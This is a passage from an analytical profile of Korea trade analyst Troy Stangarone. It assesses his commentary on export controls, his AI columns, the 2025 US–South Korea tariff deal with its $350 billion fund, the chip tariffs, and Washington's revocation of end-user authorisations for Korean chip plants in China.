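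Stangarone's three recommendations included congressional hearings on whether the export controls were flexible enough to protect security without undermining allies' businesses, and on whether the CHIPS Act conditions would discourage investment. This was a modest request that didn't require rejecting the controls. But he described the controls' purpose only as keeping a technological lead and left out the military argument, so lawmakers reading the brief would have seen the costs to South Korea in more detail than the reasons for the controls.

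He also wanted more attention to American investment in South Korea. He cited DuPont, an American chemical company that had invested after Japan's 2019 restrictions in producing photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical used to make chips. He didn't say how Congress should encourage similar projects.

His most concrete request was for visas that would let skilled South Koreans work in the United States, as the Partner with Korea Act proposed. He argued that Samsung and SK Hynix would need these workers while Americans trained for the jobs. He wrote that Congress had yet to provide visas "that were agreed to" with the KORUS FTA.

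That appears to be wrong. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Up to 15,000 Professional Work Visas Annually*, the negotiators failed to agree on a visa quota because Congress insisted that immigration was its responsibility. Any informal promise of support from American officials would not have bound Congress.

He could have made a fair argument without the claim. Singapore has a quota of 5,400 US professional visas a year, Chile 1,400 and Australia 10,500, while Canada and Mexico have no limit. South Korea has no visas set aside for it, as The Asia Business Daily's *US Congress Reintroduces Bill for Professional Employment Visa Exclusively for Koreans* reported in July 2025. Members had introduced the bill in every Congress since 2013, but it had never passed. The 2025 version offered up to 15,000 visas a year for jobs that employers could not fill with American workers.

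In *Challenges for Korea's chipmakers* (The Korea Times, August 2023), Stangarone described how Apple had considered buying up to 40 percent of the iPhone's NAND chips from YMTC, a Chinese company. American restrictions and political pressure ended the plan, protecting Samsung and SK Hynix from a cheaper rival. But China then gave YMTC $7 billion, and the company reportedly began working with Chinese equipment makers. The restrictions had helped Korean companies in the short term but may have given China more reason to build its own complete industry.

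### His AI columns of 2023 and 2024

Stangarone (2023) returned to South Korea's weakness in software in *Artificial intelligence and the future of the Korean economy*, published less than four months after ChatGPT's release. Manufacturing accounted for about 25 percent of the country's GDP, compared with 19 percent in Germany and 11 percent in the United States. He argued that South Korea's success in manufacturing had come at the expense of services, and that this neglect would now hurt manufacturing too. As carmakers and appliance companies put AI into their products, those with good hardware but poor software would fall behind.

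South Korea's start-ups could rent computing power from foreign companies, and its larger firms could buy software businesses abroad, so the country didn't have to invent everything itself. But Stangarone thought it also needed better data and more support for entrepreneurs. The GDP figures are weak evidence for his diagnosis, since a large manufacturing sector doesn't prove that services are unproductive. His observation that Samsung had yet to build a strong software business was more relevant.

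By September 2024 he was at the Wilson Center and more doubtful about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *Integrating AI into Korea's economy*, published in The Korea Times, he wrote that they made up facts and that developers were running short of data to train them. A study in Nature had found that models could degrade when trained on text from other models. He also doubted that the South Korean internet companies Kakao and Naver could match Google, Meta or Microsoft in the competition for data.

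He therefore recommended specialised models for research and product development. Google DeepMind had used one to predict 2.2 million crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. A Korean battery maker might use such predictions to choose which materials to test.

He also recommended robotics. Robots produce their own data as they work, and South Korean factories already used many of them because the workforce was shrinking. He hoped that adding AI would help small and medium-sized companies, which in 2019 were only 32 percent as productive as large ones. However, he underestimated how slow and expensive it is to collect data from physical machines compared with copying text from the internet.

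Stangarone expected language models to reach a limit "without a new technological breakthrough". General-purpose models have improved greatly since then, so a company that planned for a plateau would have made a mistake. His advice to South Korea doesn't depend on that forecast, though, because specialised models and robots could suit a manufacturing country even if chatbots keep improving.

### South Korea since the columns

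South Korea has since become more dependent on selling hardware. CSIS's 2026 analysis *Export Nation or Ecosystem Power* puts the country's 2025 semiconductor exports at a record $173.4 billion, out of $709.7 billion in total exports. That is about 24 percent, up from the 18.9 percent Stangarone gave for 2022. The main reason is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM that feed data quickly to AI processors. Samsung and SK Hynix dominate its production, according to AMRO, which monitors East Asian economies.

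The CSIS analysis gives a reason to rate this position more highly than Stangarone did. Nvidia designs its AI processors around high-bandwidth memory. Replacing that memory would mean redesigning chips, software and data centres, so its suppliers have considerable power. But CSIS concluded that South Korea still needed to move beyond exporting and that the productivity gap between its largest companies and the rest had grown.

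South Korea has adopted AI quickly but unevenly. *Transforming the Future* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the International Monetary Fund, found that the country was among the world's leaders and that big companies had higher adoption and larger productivity effects. If that pattern continues, AI could widen the gap that Stangarone hoped it would close. Chang (2026) wrote in a newspaper column, *Korea betting on AI to fix productivity will make problem worse*, that over 25 percent of businesses had adopted AI but that the productivity problem was structural and technology alone would not solve it.

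Cooperation with the United States has continued too. The two governments concluded a Technology Prosperity Deal in October 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, although American tariffs made the relationship less certain. CSIS's *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance* still calls for the two countries to build a broad technology alliance, much as Stangarone did in 2022.

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, a month after the government set up an AI safety institute, and the law took effect in January 2026. Mulrenan (2026), in *South Korea hopes to become AI leader*, described it as Asia's first comprehensive legal regime for AI. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* judged the preparations during 2025 insufficient. The works consulted contain no article by Stangarone on AI safety or regulation, only his brief remarks on data,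 bias, weapons and liability.

South Korea's AI law is meant to promote the industry as well as build public trust, and the government has applied it narrowly. *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar no bite*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the science ministry could have added to the list of high-risk uses but chose not to.

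## The Wilson Center and the return of tariffs, 2024 to 2026

Stangarone joined the Wilson Center in August or September 2024 as director of its Korea centre and deputy director of its Indo-Pacific Program. The Wilson Center says the Korea centre, which dates from 2015, aims to improve historical understanding of Korea and inform public debate about policy on the peninsula.

He arrived shortly before President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024. The Wilson Center produced a video with Stangarone when the authorities took Yoon into custody the next month. His Wilson Center biography also lists a video on American trade policy, an event on cooperation between the United States, South Korea and Japan, and *Hitting the Reset Button in the Indo-Pacific*, a publication he wrote with four others.

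The job lasted less than a year. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Wilson Center, which Congress had created, to cut its work to the minimum the law required. The centre's staff page now lists Stangarone as former staff, along with Indo-Pacific director Shihoko Goto and Kayla Orta, the Korea centre's senior associate. He evidently lost the post in these cutbacks, although no source says so directly or gives the date.

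By May 2025 he was a non-resident fellow at Carnegie Mellon. According to the university's biography, he was writing columns for The Korea Times and The Hankook Ilbo, a Korean-language daily. He probably returned to KEI in the first half of 2026. In December 2025 KEI interviewed him about tariffs and published a paper that identified him only by his Carnegie Mellon post, but by June 2026 its website listed him as a visiting senior fellow.

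His latest known public comment is from August 2026. The South Korean newspaper Munhwa Ilbo included him among four American experts assessing Trump's decision to scale back military exercises with South Korea and seek new talks with Kim Jong Un, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Troy Stangarone on Trump's Intent to Resume Talks with Kim Jong Un* (2026). His latest known writing on AI and chips is from 2025.

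### The tariffs and the laws behind them

Stangarone's December 2025 paper for the Korea Economic Institute, "The Impact of Trump's Tariffs on U.S.-South Korea Economic Cooperation", is his fullest account of how the second Trump administration changed the trade relationship he had studied for twenty years.

Trump used two laws to impose tariffs. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president "regulate" imports during a declared national emergency. Earlier presidents had used it to freeze assets and embargo trade, but never to impose tariffs. In April 2025 Trump declared the trade deficit an emergency and announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most countries, including 25 percent on South Korea. For cars and steel he used Section 232, the national-security provision that had led to South Korea's steel quota in 2018.

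The two governments reached a tentative deal in July 2025 and settled the details in October. It changed the tariffs on South Korea's main exports as follows:

| Goods | Law used | Before the deal | After the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most goods | IEEPA | 25 percent | 15 percent |
| Cars and car parts | Section 232 | 25 percent | 15 percent |
| Steel | Section 232 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Semiconductors | Section 232 (investigation under way) | none yet | terms no worse than those of comparably large suppliers |

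Stangarone cited a JP Morgan estimate that the average tariff on South Korean exports, most of which had been duty-free, would now be 13.5 percent. The Bank of Korea expected the new rates to reduce economic growth by 0.45 percentage points in 2025 and 0.6 in 2026.

Cars mattered most because cars and car parts made up nearly a third of South Korea's exports to the United States. Hyundai Motor Group had shipped 970,000 vehicles there in 2024. GM's Korean subsidiary was even more exposed, although the tariff was meant to help American industry. In 2008 Stangarone had used the subsidiary's large sales in South Korea to show that American companies could succeed there. By 2024 it sold fewer than 25,000 cars in the country and sent 410,000 to the United States.

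### The $350 billion fund

In return, South Korea promised to create a $350 billion fund for investment in the United States and to buy $100 billion of American energy. It also removed the limit on how many American cars could enter without meeting Korean safety standards. The 2018 revision had only raised that limit.

The Trump administration first demanded the whole $350 billion in cash at once. This would have used up 85 percent of South Korea's foreign-exchange reserves of about $410 billion. A country needs reserves to pay for imports and support its currency in a crisis, and officials in Seoul feared that such a payment could cause a crisis.

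The final deal split the fund in two. South Korea would put $200 billion into strategic industries, including AI, quantum computing, energy, critical minerals and pharmaceuticals, but no more than $20 billion in any year, about 5 percent of its reserves. The other $150 billion was for shipbuilding. It would come from companies' own investments and government-backed guarantees, and would not count toward the annual cap.

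With payments capped at $20 billion a year, the strategic part would take at least ten years. If payments began in 2026, South Korea would have paid at most $60 billion by the end of 2028, just before Trump's term ends. The remaining $140 billion would depend on whether later governments in both countries kept to the deal. Stangarone reported the cap as protection against a currency crisis, but didn't discuss how it also gives Seoul some bargaining power after Trump leaves.

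He also didn't compare the fund with what South Korea gained from the lower tariffs. Suppose the average imported car was worth $20,000. Cutting the tariff by ten percentage points would save $2,000 a car, or about $2.8 billion a year on the 1.38 million vehicles from Hyundai Motor Group and GM. This is far less than $20 billion, but an investment may earn its money back, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Whether the deal was worth making depends heavily on what the fund earns and who chooses the projects, and the paper says little about either.

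### The KORUS FTA after the tariffs

Stangarone called the KORUS FTA largely "dormant" because the new tariffs had overridden its duty-free terms. He thought the United States was probably not violating the agreement. It lets each government take measures that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, which leaves the judgment to that government.

In 2019 he had criticised governments, including the American one, for stretching the idea of national security. His 2025 reading of the exception is consistent with this, since a measure can be legal and still be an abuse. But it shows how little the agreement protected South Korea once Washington chose to describe a trade deficit as a security threat.

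He still wanted Seoul to keep the agreement. Its committees remained useful, and the two governments had agreed to take the non-tariff issues in the new deal to the joint committee. If a later president removed the tariffs, South Korean goods would again enter duty-free, while many competitors' goods would not.

### His advice to Seoul

Stangarone recommended that the South Korean government and companies explain how their plans would make America safer, stronger and more prosperous, the test that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, had set for each policy. He said new investments should follow the Trump administration's priorities, such as shipbuilding, AI and nuclear power, where they made economic sense. He didn't suggest abandoning existing projects in electric vehicles and clean energy, which the administration disliked.

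This was sensible advice for the next few years, but factories operate for much longer than a president's term. Under Biden, South Korean companies had pledged to invest $140 billion in semiconductors, electric vehicles and batteries, partly because his administration wanted them to. Electric vehicles and batteries then fell out of favour under Trump. Investments chosen to please Trump could face the same problem after 2028.

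Stangarone also wanted South Korean companies to use the United States as an export base, since Trump's deals were lowering foreign tariffs on American goods. He gave no example of a product that would be cheaper to export from the United States than from South Korea. Factories in the United States would often pay tariffs on imported steel and parts, and more than half of South Korea's exports to the country were goods used to make other products. He suggested investing in local supplies of scarce inputs, such as high-quality steel for cars, which would reduce this cost over time.

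Bringing in skilled workers was another obstacle. In September 2025 immigration officers raided a battery plant that Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building in Georgia. Stangarone wrote that the raid raised doubts about whether investing in the United States was viable. It also made a request in his 2023 brief for Congress look more important. The brief had asked for visas so that skilled South Koreans could help start up new American plants.

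Last, he recommended that South Korea depend less on both the United States and China. He suggested joining the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries, and working with other medium-sized economies that wanted open trade. He recognised that European, Japanese and Chinese companies would be looking for the same new customers. The recommendation partly conflicts with his advice on exporting from America, because a company that moves production there sells to more countries but gives Washington more control over its factories.

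### The Supreme Court ruling

Stangarone expected the 2025 deal to be the start of a process rather than a lasting settlement, and by February 2026 Washington had already raised the possibility of restoring the 25 percent tariff. In *Why Korea Must Learn the New Trump Trade Playbook*, Atkinson and Kim (2026) argued that many people in Seoul were wrong to treat the threat as procedure or rhetoric. American trade policy, they argued, now depended on how quickly partners delivered promised investments.

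On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's use of IEEPA for tariffs. Stangarone had written that the administration might lose and would then turn to other laws, perhaps after a period of relief for exporters. *The Semiconductor "Pax Silica"*, published by the Nepali research institute NIICE, reports that Washington turned to Section 232 and to Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, using the latter to impose a 15 percent surcharge on imports from around the world. Section 122 allows a surcharge of up to 15 percent for 150 days, as Stangarone's paper had explained. Exporters therefore got little relief, at least on goods covered by the surcharge.

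The Stimson Center's *Survival in the New Age of Trade* (2026) asked what Seoul had agreed to if the tariffs behind the deal were unlawful. For most goods the question was hard to answer, because South Korea had promised $350 billion partly to obtain a 15 percent rate that every country now seemed to face. But the ruling didn't affect the Section 232 tariffs, so if South Korea abandoned the deal, it would risk a return to a 25 percent tariff on cars, its largest export to the United States.

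The ruling also strengthened the case for keeping the KORUS FTA. A Section 122 surcharge is added to existing tariffs, which were zero for most South Korean goods under the agreement, so the total for those goods would be 15 percent. The same goods from a country without a trade agreement would be subject to the ordinary tariff as well. The agreement could therefore give South Korean exporters a small advantage even before a future president removed the surcharge.

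### The chip tariffs of 2026

The 2025 tariffs had not covered semiconductors, but Stangarone warned that they could still face tariffs under Section 232. On 14 January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced AI chips. According to ZUM, a South Korean news portal, the tariff covered only chips above set levels of processing performance and memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. It did not directly target the memory chips that South Korea mainly sells.

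Memory makers still had reason to worry. In the Korea Times column *Illusion of 'no less favorable' status* (2026), Kang Seung-woo quotes US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying they can "pay a 100 percent tariff, or they can build in America".

South Korea's protection was a promise of terms "no less favorable" than those for any partner with at least as much semiconductor trade. Officials in Seoul understood this as equal treatment with Taiwan. But under Taiwan's deal, announced the same month, the tariffs a company faces depend on how much capacity it adds in the United States. While a Taiwanese company builds a plant there, it can import chips tariff-free up to two and a half times the capacity it is adding. Financial News (2026), a South Korean newspaper, reported that the allowance falls to one and a half times once the plant is finished.

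For example, a company building a plant that could produce 100,000 wafers a year could import the equivalent of 250,000 tariff-free. The same formula would help only those South Korean companies building in America, and their allowance would depend on how much they built. A fixed low rate would be a different kind of benefit, which Taiwan might then claim too. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea Wants the Full AI Stack. Canada Can Help* concluded that it was unclear what the promise required and that the United States would decide. Stangarone had listed the promise as one of the deal's benefits without asking how to compare different kinds of terms.

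The foundation reports that semiconductors made up 43.8 percent of South Korea's exports in June 2026, compared with about 24 percent in 2025. June may have been an unusual month, but the increase makes his advice to diversify more important than when he wrote.

### Validated End-User status

The October 2022 export controls created a separate problem for Samsung and SK Hynix's plants in China. The Biden administration gave the companies a one-year waiver and then Validated End-User (VEU) status, a standing authorisation that the government can cancel. American officials examine a named plant once, and suppliers can then ship approved equipment, software and technology to it without a licence each time.

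In August 2025, the Trump administration cancelled the validated end-user authorizations for Korean-owned plants in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) covered Samsung's plant, SK Hynix's plant and the former Intel plant in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought. The change took effect after 120 days, at the end of December. The bureau expected 1,000 more licence applications a year, each taking about half an hour to submit. This estimate did not include the time a plant would wait for an answer.

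Washington said it was closing a "Biden-era loophole". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, said the administration wanted to close loopholes, "particularly those that put U.S. companies at a competitive disadvantage". The bureau would license what the plants needed to keep operating, but not equipment to expand them or upgrade their technology.

*US Policy Shift Complicates South Korean Semiconductor Operations in China*, published in The Diplomat in September 2025, argued against this policy. Stangarone almost certainly wrote it, because Liu's CNN report *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China* quotes two sentences from the article word for word and attributes them to him.

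He argued that a ban on upgrades would help Chinese memory companies. Samsung was moving its Chinese plant from 128-layer to 286-layer NAND, but its Chinese rival YMTC had already begun producing 294-layer NAND. YMTC had 8 percent of global production and planned to reach 15 percent by 2026. CXMT, another Chinese company, was growing quickly in DRAM. If the South Korean plants couldn't buy better equipment, they would gradually lose customers to these companies, whose growth the export controls were meant to slow.

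He also thought the administration was being inconsistent. It was letting Nvidia and AMD sell some AI chips to China, partly to keep Chinese companies dependent on American products. He thought that, by the same reasoning, it should want Chinese buyers to keep using memory from an ally's companies.

The comparison is partly sound, but selling a finished chip is different from placing advanced equipment in a Chinese factory, where it stays and local workers learn to use it. Stangarone didn't weigh this risk in the article. He acknowledged that Chinese subsidies would probably have helped YMTC and CXMT gain market share even without the ban, so he was claiming only that the ban would speed up the change.

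His answer to the American complaint about competition was also incomplete. He pointed out that no American company still had a chip plant in China, so the South Koreans weren't gaining an advantage over American plants there. But Samsung and SK Hynix compete around the world with Micron, an American memory maker, and their Chinese plants could put it at a disadvantage.

### What happened to the licences

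The worst fears about supplies did not come true. The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* reported that, at the end of 2025, the United States approved the next year's shipments to the two companies' plants in China. The companies received annual licences with limits on quantity, so they didn't need approval for every shipment but had to negotiate again each year.

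Upgrades continued as well. In August 2026, Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that both companies were increasing spending on equipment for their Chinese NAND plants through 2027. Two months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), citing Reuters, wrote that Samsung had confirmed it was modernising in close cooperation with Washington. The article added that the licensing rules limited what the companies could do. Stangarone had said that the fate of the upgrades was unclear, and the outcome was milder than the policy Washington first announced.

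SK Hynix wanted to add capacity at Dalian by putting American equipment into unused space there. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, and said it needed revenue from a larger and more advanced Dalian plant to help pay for them. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reported that Solidigm's executives had met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times since late August. Lutnick and Kessler had seemed excited about the New York plants, but in late October Kessler still opposed sending more American tools to expand or upgrade production in China.

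Solidigm dropped the New York project on 4 December 2026, according to Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). The licences for Dalian had still not arrived, but the delay wasn't the only cause. A source told Reuters that a slowdown in the NAND market had contributed, and a federal tax credit was due to expire at the end of the year.

In his Diplomat article, Stangarone had warned that Washington might use the licences to demand more investment in the United States. Licences and investment did become linked, but in this case the company offered the investment and asked for a licence in return. His advice to fit investments to American priorities was also difficult to apply to this project. A memory plant in New York matched the administration's aim of bringing chip production home, but to pay for it the company needed to expand in China, which the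 administration didn't want to allow.
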